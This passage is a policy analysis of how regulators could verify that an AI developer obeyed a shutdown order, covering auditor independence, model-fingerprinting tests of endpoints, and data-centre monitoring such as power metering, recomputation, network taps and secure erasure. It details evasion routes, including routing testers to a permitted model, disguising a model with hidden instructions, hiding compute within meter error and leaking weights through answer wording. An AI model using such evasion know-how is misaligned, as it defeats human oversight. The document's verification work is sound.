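Auditors who depend on AI companies for income and access may hesitate to report a failed shutdown. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports. SB 813 addresses the most blatant form of this problem by barring payment that depends on an IVO's findings, though developers may pay IVOs market rates. The rule does not prevent a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year.

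The November report recommends that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to evaluations itself, and AB 1 would provide for state-assigned evaluators. State assignment would remove most of the commercial pressure on auditors, because an auditor who displeased a developer could not lose the next contract for it. Anthropic has itself suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, in a policy framework that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Personal ties would remain, since few people have the necessary expertise and they often change employers. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined Cal OES, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field, but they are a reason to rotate auditors between companies and temporarily bar them from joining developers they have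 tested.

Business groups object that there are too few competent auditors. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The objection was reasonable, and the two new laws partly address it by requiring such standards. But a shortage of auditors is a poor reason to postpone mandatory audits indefinitely, because few firms will train auditors before anyone has to hire them. Illinois' legislature has passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits of large developers, which would create some demand. A shutdown drill also requires different skills from judging whether a model could help to build a weapon. Engineers who run large data centres already know how to do much of the work, such as finding machines,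 reading logs and timing stops.

Secrecy is a harder problem. A thief could learn from a complete drill report where the weights are, and a saboteur could learn how to turn the models off, so the state should not publish it in full. Under SB 53, as the Legislature passed it, critical incident reports and companies' assessments of risks from internal use are already exempt from the state's public records law. Under SB 813, an IVO may redact trade secrets and security details from its annual report, but must describe what it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. That report covers the IVO's methods, governance and funding but need not include audit results, so a developer could fail a drill without the state finding out. A future law could require the IVO to send full results to Cal OES and publish only the date, the slowest stopping time, the number of copies that survived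 and whether the developer had fixed the faults.

The direct cost of a drill is small for the largest companies. A model that earns $10 billion a year brings in about $1.1 million an hour, so four one-hour drills would put less than 0.05 per cent of its annual revenue at risk. The developer would also pay the auditors. Customers could lose more than the developer if the model stopped while they were using it to run a hospital's scheduling system or respond to a cyberattack. The state could exempt such services from surprise drills and test them at agreed times, though those tests would show less about how quickly the services stop in an emergency. The November report also recommends a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public cloud service. The surcharge would make each audit more expensive without paying for any drills. The money would do more for verification if it paid for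 the auditors the state assigns.

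## Experiments in identifying a model from its answers

Drills and embedded evaluators currently require the developer's agreement, but an official could start testing public endpoints within minutes of the developer's two o'clock confirmation. The results were easy to interpret in June 2026 because requests for Fable failed. They would be harder to interpret if an endpoint kept answering under another model's name, because the official would have to work out which model wrote the answers.

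Asking the model for its name is unreliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave three models a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's Llama, which made the models identify themselves correctly much less often. Without that instruction, the models could still usually name only their family and developer, so a suspended model and a permitted model from the same family might give the same reply. Comparing answers word for word doesn't work either, because models choose words partly at random. Even when Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 queries to commercial services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models.

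### Comparing two sets of answers

Researchers send the same prompts repeatedly to an endpoint and compare the set of answers with reference samples, which are answers collected earlier from a known model. They then use a two-sample test to judge whether both sets could have come from the same model.

Even a trivial prompt can work. When Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked models for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while GPT-4o varied mainly between 42, 37 and 57. A common measure of such differences is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference model, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the endpoint, and *k* measures how similar two answers are, then

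MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E means the average over many pairs. Suppose the suspended model always answers 42, and the endpoint answers 42 in 40 per cent of cases, 37 in 30 per cent and 57 in 30 per cent. Let *k* be 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two answers from the suspended model always match, two from the endpoint match 34 per cent of the time, and one from each matches 40 per cent of the time. MMD² is therefore 1 + 0.34 − 0.80 = 0.54. If both sets came from the same model, it would be zero apart from chance variation.

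To allow for chance, the tester can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random many times and recalculate the measure for each split. If the value for the original sets is larger than 95 per cent of the values for the random splits, the tester concludes that the models differ. When the models are the same, the tester will wrongly conclude that they differ about 5 per cent of the time. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

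The official needs to collect the reference samples before the shutdown, because afterwards the model should no longer be running. Bruckner gathered 326,047 answers from 165 models for only $34.44. A regulator could keep samples from every large public model and collect new ones after each update. For a model with restricted access, such as Mythos 5, an approved customer would have to collect the samples.

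### From commercial audits to shutdown checks

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this method to companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. They used prompts such as the opening of a Wikipedia paragraph, and measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token (a word or part of a word). In simulations with about 250 answers per test, the median power was 77.4 per cent against models that had been compressed or given a hidden watermark. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and found that the answers from 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

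The test was meant to check whether customers were getting the model they had paid for, so a significant difference was evidence of a problem. After a shutdown, the official is looking for a match with the suspended model, which the test cannot prove. With only ten answers, it would probably show no significant difference between the suspended model and many unrelated ones.

A better design uses two sets of reference samples, one from the suspended model and one from the permitted model that the endpoint is supposed to be serving. If the endpoint's answers differ significantly from the permitted model's but not from the suspended model's, the official has good reason to investigate.

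Reversing the question also changes what the published error rates mean. For *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built six endpoints whose true models they knew. Model equality testing wrongly accepted a substitute as the advertised model in 18.67 per cent of decisions and wrongly rejected an honest endpoint in 4.67 per cent. If the suspended model were the reference, 18.67 per cent would be the rate of false accusations and 4.67 per cent the rate of missed violations. LLMmap, a tool that finds the closest match in a library of known models, had lower error rates, at 5 and 3 per cent. It also suits an official better because it names a model.

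The same team tested resellers that hide where their answers come from. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the LLMmap check, including two sold as GPT-5 whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. A reseller that still advertises a suspended model may therefore be selling a different one.

### Newer tests

In a later test, Bruckner compares models' one-word answers to ten simple requests, such as naming a colour or flipping a coin, in four languages. In another, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for short random strings and train a classifier to recognise the patterns in each model's strings.

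*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions about obscure facts. Most models know common facts, and no model answers consistently about very obscure ones, so the method uses questions in between. One model repeatedly gives the same answer to such a question, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. For example, a model might always give the same incorrect height for a minor mountain. If an endpoint repeats dozens of the suspended model's unusual mistakes, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

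Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. They adjust for differences in how providers set the model's randomness, then count the answers that are still too surprising. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, but needs only text from the endpoint.

| Test | Evidence per audit | Different models detected | Same model wrongly reported as different |
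|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | 240 one-word answers | About 90% | About 10% |
| Zhang, Zhang and Qin | 80 random strings | 85% on average, with 30% of requests going to a substitute | 1.7% |
| Fang and colleagues | 105 to 681 factual questions | 155 of 155 substitutions | 0 of 16 |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 ordinary requests | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests going to a substitute | At most 6.9% |

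These figures come from different tasks, so they cannot be used to rank the tests, but the factual questions look the most promising for a shutdown check. Fang and colleagues also tried six configurations with different instructions, randomness settings and added documents. Their test detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials on the correct model, while model equality testing raised false alarms in 29 of those 30. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting question preparation.

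Bruckner's test is better for a quick first search. It has already found that the answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, were about as close to those of an open Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are. Such a match suggests that one model is being sold under another's name, but it does not prove who made the model. Even with all 40 combinations of request and language, the test's equal error rate (the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common) was 7.3 per cent. If an official searched 200 endpoints for the suspended model, about 15 unrelated ones might appear to match, and the official would need to check those again with a stronger test. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, so the test may not work on some of the most capable models.

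Some methods need more than text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which reveal small changes much faster than finished text does. But Cai and colleagues found in a March 2025 survey that several providers, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, did not return these probabilities. A developer could also stop returning them to avoid detection. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs a local copy of the reference model, so outsiders can use it only for open models. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses a model's internal states, so an official could apply it only after obtaining the weights. For services that sell agents, *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes.

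### When one request in a hundred gets through

The earlier calculation for a forgotten group of copies on the cloud platform assumed that an official would recognise every answer from the suspended model, but real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 1 per cent of requests, at random, still reach the suspended model, and a probe (a test request and its answer) that reaches it identifies it 90 per cent of the time. Each probe then has a 0.9 per cent chance of finding the leak, and the chance that *n* probes all miss it is 0.991 to the power *n*. With 332 probes this falls just below 5 per cent, so the official has a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit.

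But if each probe also has a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the same run produces about three false alarms. There is a 96 per cent chance of at least one hit even if the model is off, so a single hit is almost no evidence that it is still running.

The official therefore has to test the total number of hits. If the model is off, 332 probes would produce 3.3 hits on average, with only about a 5 per cent chance of seven or more. The leak would raise the average to 6.3, but the chance of reaching seven would still be only about 44 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the leak while keeping the risk of a false accusation at about 5 per cent, the official would need roughly 2,000 probes.

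Making the probes more distinctive would help more than adding probes. Zhang, Zhang and Qin show that a single hit is good evidence only if the false alarm rate per probe is no more than the acceptable overall rate divided by the number of probes. Here that limit is 5 per cent divided by 332, or about one in 6,600. No single random number could be that distinctive, but a group of factual questions might be. Fang and colleagues put up to ten questions in one request, and one model answers them all. An official could take even one reply seriously if it repeated eight or nine of the suspended model's unusual errors.

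The experiments have mostly looked for larger leaks. The test by Fang and colleagues detected the mixture 95 per cent of the time only once the other model was answering 15 to 55 per cent of requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that when the models were easy to tell apart, detecting a 40 per cent share took about 8 queries, and the number roughly doubled each time the share halved, reaching about 64 at 5 per cent. If the pattern continued, a 1 per cent leak would take about 320. For models that are hard to tell apart, halving the share roughly quadruples the number of queries.

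These calculations also assume that requests reach the suspended model at random. If the leak affects only one customer's account or one region, an official who tests from elsewhere could send a million probes without finding it. It is better to spread the probes over many accounts, regions and platforms, and to repeat them wherever hits cluster.

### Close relatives and altered copies

A developer that wanted to hide a suspended model would probably serve it under the name of a closely related model, because customers would be less likely to notice. This is also the hardest case for tests to detect. Gao and colleagues distinguished nearly every pair of models in their simulations, but the power of their test fell to about 75 per cent for some pairs within the Llama family. In the experiments by Mei and colleagues, the hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model.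 On one service, their test detected it in long answers at most 7 per cent of the time, even when it handled a quarter of the 400 requests.

A suspended model can stop resembling its own reference samples after a little extra training. Gao and colleagues could detect a change more than half the time after only 42 steps of further training. That sensitivity is useful to a customer, but a developer could exploit it by training the suspended model slightly and presenting it as new.

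Tests of ancestry try to detect whether one model was derived from another. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, make small changes to a prompt and compare how two models' answers shift, on the theory that a derived model's answers will shift much as its parent's do. Their method did better than earlier ones of its kind on a standard benchmark. But text alone is weak evidence of ancestry. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes text-only methods as less reliable than those that examine a model's weights, and Bruckner assigned models to the right family only 59.5 per cent of the time. One documented descendant of Llama resembled Qwen models more than any Llama model. If an order covers derived versions, officials will usually need the developer's training records as well.

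Ordinary differences in how companies run a model can also mislead a tester. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists new software, different chips and requests sent to misconfigured servers among the possible causes of changed answers. The official should therefore collect reference samples from each platform that offers the model. Otherwise a copy on the cloud platform might go unnoticed because its answers differ from those the model gave in Ohio.

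### Avoiding detection

A provider that recognises a test can treat it differently from other requests. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could send suspected test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. After a shutdown order, a developer could similarly send anyone it suspects of testing to a permitted model and keep serving the suspended model to established customers.

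Probes should therefore look like ordinary traffic. Repeated requests for random strings are fairly conspicuous. Factual questions are less so, and Fang and colleagues used a cheap model to reword them in several styles without losing any detections. The accounts matter as much as the wording, because a new account that sends 2,000 short questions on the afternoon of a shutdown order will attract attention whatever the questions are. Officials could ask existing customers to mix the probes into their normal use, or open accounts months ahead and use them regularly.

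The developer could also disguise the answers. Bruckner argues that a provider can defeat the one-word test only by imitating the advertised model so closely that it might as well run it. That protects customers, who want to know they are getting the advertised model. It doesn't protect regulators, because a developer hiding a suspended model only has to make it look unlike itself, and a hidden instruction may be enough to do that. When one service added its own instructions to the advertised model, Mei and colleagues' test classified it as a different model in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. The disguise is harder if the regulator also compares the endpoint with the permitted model, because the developer must then imitate that model too.

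### Copies without a public endpoint

None of these tests can reach the agent fleet or a private copy on a server abroad. They can reach a private customer's endpoint only if that customer helps, as the companies that kept Mythos Preview in June could have done.

For the internal fleet, officials would need an employee's access or checks on the computation inside the data centre. With the operator's help, they could also do more than compare sets of answers. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts such comparisons with checks that reuse the original run's random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. If the operator supplies the seed, inspectors who have the weights can repeat a recorded request and see whether the claimed model produces nearly the same tokens.

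## Proposals to monitor data centres directly

An agent fleet has no public endpoint, but it runs on chips that draw power, give off heat and exchange data. Several research groups propose using these physical traces to check what a data centre is running. Most of them focus on treaties between rival states, where a country might secretly train a large model on thousands of chips over several months. A violation of a shutdown order may be smaller and shorter, such as one copy of the suspended model running on a single rack for an afternoon.

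### What instruments can measure

Power is the simplest measurement. When a model stops and nothing replaces it, its chips go idle and the site draws less electricity. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how these sites affect the power network, puts the power still drawn when idle at 20 to 25 per cent. It also describes how training jobs can idle much of a site's hardware, so that power drops towards that level within seconds and recovers just as quickly. A sudden fall in power is therefore evidence of a shutdown only if it lasts.

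Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat, so the cooling system provides a second, slower measure of power use. This is mainly useful for detecting power that bypasses the meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing the metered power with the heat a site gives off, because the operator may have a hidden cable or an unmetered generator.

Network traffic should fall when a model stops answering customers. But encrypted answers from a suspended model look much like those from a permitted one, and agents that edit files inside the data centre may send very little data out.

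Chips also have counters that record how busy they are and how much memory is in use. A large model's weights fill much of that memory, so a sharp drop in memory use suggests that the operator has unloaded them. However, the operator's own software reads these counters and can report false values.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program that a cloud customer can run without special permissions. It measures how long each part of a chip takes to reach each region of memory, which produces a pattern that helps to identify the chip. It also uses network evidence to estimate roughly where the chip is. Inspectors could use the program to confirm that the cloud platform is showing them the same machines as last month, but it does not check which model is running on them.

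| Measurement | What it may reveal after an order | What else could cause the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Chips have gone idle | A pause in training, or requests moved to another site |
| Cooling | The site produces less heat | Cooler weather or new fan settings |
| Network traffic | Fewer answers are leaving | A quiet hour, or agents working inside the site |
| Chip activity | Chips are idle or their memory is empty | Falsified counters |
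| Location | The machine is the one on the developer's list | The same machine running an undeclared model |

Finer measurements of power can distinguish kinds of computing work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which a sensor coil around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. The researchers also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector hardened against disguises caught at least 99 per cent of the training, even though it had not been trained on the disguise being tested.

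A detector that distinguishes training from inference would help to enforce a ban on training. After a shutdown order, however, the permitted models in Ohio are still doing inference, so even a correct report of "inference" does not show whether the model that was ordered shut down is still running.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) comes closer to what a regulator needs. Its detector learns the electrical pattern of each workload that the operator has declared and raises an alarm at anything else. In two test runs not used for training, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the time windows containing declared work. But the verifier must first record every declared workload over several days. When the reference came from a single run, the detector flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

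### Asking the chips themselves

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its own state. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, explains how it works. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip. When the chip starts, it combines the secret with measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, to produce a signing key. A chain of five certificates connects that key to NVIDIA, so an outsider can check that the statement comes from a genuine chip.

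The chip's report identifies its firmware and driver but not the model it is running. A related technology, confidential computing, runs software in a protected area of the chip and can also prove which code is running there. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes extending these separate features to a whole data centre and adding tamper-evident cameras whose footage third parties could view. If every chip had to report a hash of the weights it loaded, a regulator could look for the suspended model's hash directly.

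Reports from the chips themselves would be the most precise evidence, but they depend on the chips' security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel and AMD technologies of this kind. Some flaws are in the silicon, where software updates cannot repair them. Chips outside the scheme would also send no reports, so a regulator would still need a complete list of chips.

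### How much a power meter can miss

Suppose the developer's Oregon site draws 100 MW, its meter is accurate to 1 per cent, and each AI chip uses 1.4 kW including its share of the other equipment. The meter could then be off by 1 MW, enough to power about 700 chips. Supermicro's *Secure AI* describes AI servers with 8 chips and racks with 72. About 10 copies of the suspended model could run within the meter's error if each copy needs a whole rack, or about 90 if each needs only a server.

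Substitution causes a bigger problem than metering error. Suppose the suspended model used 30 MW, and the developer reassigns its chips to a permitted model within the hour. Total power would barely change whether the developer obeyed the order in this way or did nothing.

A separate meter on each rack would solve the first problem. On the same assumptions, a 72-chip rack draws about 100 kW, so an error of 1 per cent is less than the power that one chip uses. The site would need roughly 1,000 meters. They would be most useful on racks that the developer says it has switched off, because a rack without power cannot run anything.

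Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much computation an operator could hide on racks that are still working, even from a perfect meter, and found that it was a lot. The energy a chip uses for one operation depends on its voltage and on the format of the numbers, their values and where the chip stores them, all of which the operator controls. Suppose an honest operation can use anywhere from 1 to 2 units of energy. An operator that declares 100 operations could then use up to 200 units without raising suspicion. If it does the declared work with 100 units, it has 100 left, which is enough for 200 hidden operations at half a unit each.

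The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. The upper limit is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

β = min[ *h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀)/*r*ₓ + Δ*E*/(*r*ₓ*C*), γ(1 − *h*) ].

Here β is the hidden work as a share of *C*, the most work of the declared kind that the machine could do in the period, and *h* is the declared work as a share of *C*. A declared operation uses at most *r*₁ and at least *r*₀ of energy, and a hidden one uses at least *r*ₓ. The uncertainty about energy used for anything other than computing is Δ*E*, and γ is the speed of the hidden work relative to the declared work. If the declared work fills half the time and the hidden work uses a format that runs twice as fast, the second quantity is 1, which is a full machine's worth of hidden work.

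In measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, power readings could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the declared capacity in the worst case. That figure assumes all the conditions most favourable to a cheat, which may not be achievable at once. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times the declared capacity when the verifier could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions.

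At the Oregon site, which would have about 71,000 chips, 0.059 is equivalent to about 4,200 chips, enough for 58 copies of a model that needs a full rack. The figures would differ for newer chips, but the gap is too large for better meters alone to close.

### Accounting for the computation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025) does not rely on any one instrument. Operators of large data centres first declare which chips they have and what they use them for. The verifier then has four tasks, divided between the computation that operators have declared and any that they have not. After a shutdown, the tasks would be to check that:

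1. the declared work really took place, so that an answer recorded as coming from a permitted model did come from it;
2. the declared work was allowed, which means that the "permitted" model is not the suspended one or a derivative of it;
3. the known data centres did no other work;
4. the developer has no other data centres.

The third task is compute accounting. The verifier counts the hours that chips were active and subtracts the hours that the declared work should have taken. Suppose 1,000 chips are active for four hours, or 4,000 chip-hours. If the developer's records show work that would take 3,600 chip-hours when run efficiently, 400 are unexplained. That is equivalent to 100 chips running for all four hours, enough for one copy of a model that needs a full rack or a dozen copies of one that needs a single server.

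The unexplained hours may also be ordinary waste. Depending on the task and the software, a chip may do anywhere from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the work it is theoretically capable of. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives another innocent cause: chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A training run declared at 10²⁵ operations might have used one and a half times as many. If the verifier allows for such waste, a dishonest operator can hide work within the allowance.

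To find undeclared data centres, the paper suggests inspections, satellite images, information from suppliers, and tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their destruction. These methods suit large sites, which need power lines and cooling equipment that are hard to conceal. However, a single rack drawing 100 kW would fit in an ordinary commercial building. At that scale, sales records from chip suppliers and invoices from cloud companies are more promising than satellite images, though they would not show chips that the developer bought second-hand or through another company.

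The design also has six largely independent layers of evidence, so that the check can still work if one instrument fails: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. According to the paper, determined operators will likely be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while the layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation.

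The main obstacle to using the design to verify a shutdown is that it is meant to detect thousands of chips working for months. According to the paper, a small deployment could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error. A small deployment also needs few people, so there are fewer potential whistleblowers.

### Recomputing a sample of the answers

The first of the four tasks, checking that declared work took place, has advanced the most. The verifier picks some recorded requests at random, reruns them on the claimed model, and compares the results.

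Repeating a request often gives slightly different numbers, which makes verification difficult. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and chips do not always add in the same order. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that results were identical to the last bit when five things were the same: the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, the way the operator had divided the model among chips, and the number of requests that the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

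Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates four types of NVIDIA chip on ordinary processors, so that a verifier does not need to own or trust those chips. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values without error. The model tested was small, with about 4 billion parameters, and had a simpler design than most leading models. The computing needed to check a much larger model still seems manageable. Rechecking 3,200 requests a day would take about three server processors for the basic arithmetic alone, or at least thirty with the extra work of imitating the chips.

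Recomputation could distinguish a suspended model from a close relative, which text-only tests often cannot do. If the developer's records attribute an answer to a permitted model but the suspended one produced it, inspectors who run the permitted model on the same request will get numbers that do not match those recorded. They need the permitted model's weights for this, but can leave the suspended model switched off.

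A developer could cheat if inspectors compared only the model's internal values. It could let the suspended model write an answer, feed the finished text through the permitted model, and record the resulting internal values. These values would be genuine and would match on a recheck. *DiFR* describes this weakness and suggests checking the choice of tokens as well. With the same random seed, an honest rerun picks the same token more than 98 per cent of the time. Text written by another model would differ from the permitted model's choices far more often.

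Customers could do a version of this check themselves. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a design in which the provider records hashes of blocks of its computation, and the customer reruns selected blocks inside a secure area of a processor without seeing the proprietary weights.

These methods can recompute only work that the operator recorded, so the verifier also needs a way to confirm that the records are complete.

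### A monitoring system for existing data centres

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It proposes a system that a verifier could add to existing data centres using parts already on the market. The operator groups its machines inside a perimeter that only monitored cables cross. For inference, a perimeter could enclose as few as several hundred chips. The system then works in five steps.

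1. A device on each cable, called a network tap, copies all the traffic and computes hashes of it.
2. The hashes go to the verifier over an optical fibre. A splitter gives the operator an identical copy, so that it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator keeps the traffic itself, with a list of which hashes belong to which requests.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator puts the matching data into an isolated audit room inside its own data centre.
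5. Computers in the room check that the data match the hashes, rerun the requests, and apply whatever rule is in force. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

Confidential data never leave the data centre, even in encrypted form. The audit room has at least three sets of computers: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. All must agree before a verdict goes out. The two sides therefore do not need a chip that both trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible for rival states.

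If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about which model it used, or there may be a technical fault. If the computers' results differ, no verdict is sent out of the room and an investigation begins.

The system depends on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors must continuously monitor who enters the building, which machines they touch, the cables to the taps, and any radio or sound signals that could carry data around the taps. Inspectors also examine random samples of the equipment.

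Verifying a shutdown would depend heavily on where the perimeter is placed. Taps around the whole Oregon site would miss requests from an agent fleet to a model in the same building. Taps around each group of chips would capture those requests, because the agents' programs would have to reach the model through a monitored cable. The regulator would already hold hashes of Monday afternoon's traffic and could ask for samples from after two o'clock.

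Random sampling can show that violations are rare but not that there are none. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of all requests broke the rules. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1 per cent of that is 17 million. That many violations might be acceptable under a treaty, but not under an order to stop a model. The regulator should therefore sample most heavily where it has reason to suspect violations, such as in the pools that served the suspended model that morning.

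Designing the taps is a separate research project. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that also rewrites unused fields in each packet of data and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that an operator cannot hide messages in them. An operator can still encode secret data in small variations in the wording of the model's answers. They estimate that a fleet of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second in this way. At that rate, an operator could copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days and then run it elsewhere. Exact recomputation would largely prevent this, because it leaves the operator no unexplained variation to exploit.

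Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the audit room. A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator show that a particular model produced an answer, without the operator revealing the weights or the request. One proof for a model with 13 billion parameters now takes a chip about 13 minutes. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, which is a useful sample, but leading models have far more parameters.

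Researchers have tested many of the parts but not a complete system.

| Method | What researchers have built or tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising work from power | Recordings from single chips | Telling a suspended model from a permitted one across a site |
| Limiting hidden work with power readings | Measurements on A100 chips | Current chips at full scale |
| Exact recomputation | Repeat runs on several NVIDIA chips, and imitation of one small model | Imitation of the designs most leading models use, and of other makers' chips |
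| Hashing all traffic | A software simulation at 39 megabits a second | The device itself, on links over 2,000 times faster |
| Audit room | Some of the components | The room as a whole |
| Secure erasure | A Raspberry Pi, and speed tests on an AI server | A full cluster |

Data are scarce even for simple power monitoring. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its detector on artificial power readings because the researchers had no real ones. Developers could help with little effort by releasing old readings with the sensitive details removed.

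### Erasing the weights, or sealing them

Monitoring shows what a machine is doing. A regulator may also want to confirm that a machine no longer holds the model. An operator could move the files to another part of the disk and then show the regulator an empty folder.

Proof of secure erasure avoids this problem by filling the memory completely. The verifier sends a random starting value, from which the machine computes enough data to fill all of its memory and disks. The verifier then requests the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a thousandth of a second for each reply. If the machine kept the weights, it has no room for some of the data, and it can't recompute the missing data in time because each value depends on a long chain of earlier ones.

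If an operator secretly keeps a one-terabyte model on a machine with 15 terabytes of disk, each challenge has a one in fifteen chance of landing on data the model displaced. About 45 challenges would therefore have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the model.

Engineers at Amodo Design have tested memory wiping on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports that they overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. From speed tests on an AI server, they estimate that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes for the memory alone, and more than 24 hours with the disks included. The verifier has to wipe connected machines at the same time, or the operator could move the weights between them. The operating system must also stay in place, so a small space can't be wiped. The engineers expect to keep this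 space below one gigabyte, far too little to hold a large model.

Even a perfect wipe doesn't rule out copies of the weights elsewhere, such as on a backup tape, the cloud platform or an engineer's drive, and the operator could load them again after the inspectors leave. Erasure is useful for clearing a known group of machines before they return to other work, or before the verifier begins to monitor everything that enters them.

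Wiping the machines that served the model also conflicts with the AI Kill Switch Act's proposed duty to preserve the weights, unless the developer first puts one copy into sealed custody. Dividing the encryption key to that copy among the developer, the regulator and a court would be safer than leaving the whole key with one custodian, because all three would have to agree before anyone could load the model.

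Investigators will need somewhere to run the sealed model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes "trusted clusters" that could serve this purpose, although it proposes them for checking operators' declarations. The verifier supplies and guards the computers, so it knows they work properly. The developer controls everything that leaves the room that houses them, so nobody can steal the weights. The room would also need to keep a suspended model away from the internet and outside tools, since the model may be the reason for the order.

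Before the wipe, the regulator must confirm that the developer has handed over the right model. A hash of the weights recorded before the order would be enough to confirm this. Without one, inspectors could use exact recomputation. If the sealed weights reproduce a random sample of Monday morning's answers down to the last bit, they are the weights that were serving customers. This test shows that the sealed copy is genuine but does not rule out other copies.

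### From treaties to a domestic order

A government dealing with one company has several advantages over a state checking a rival. The treaty designs have to work even if a government and all its companies conspire. Domestically, the cloud platform is usually a separate business with its own meters and invoices, which the developer cannot alter. Officials can compel testimony and prosecute people who lie. The regulator can also choose monitoring equipment from a supplier it trusts, and the developer need not trust every chip inside. A domestic system could therefore do without some of the most expensive parts of the treaty designs, such as three sets of computers in every audit room.

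Monitoring would still be expensive. Cankaya's working paper aims to keep its cost below 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware being monitored, and ideally below 1 per cent. At $30,000 each, the price that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* uses for an older chip, the Oregon site's 71,000 chips would cost about $2.1 billion. One per cent of that is $21 million, roughly one day's maximum fine under the AI Kill Switch Act, and 10 per cent is $210 million. These figures are only targets, because nobody has built the system. The lower figure would be reasonable for a site that runs the most dangerous models, but the higher one would be hard to justify for orders that may come once in several years, unless the equipment also served other purposes, such as detecting the theft of weights.

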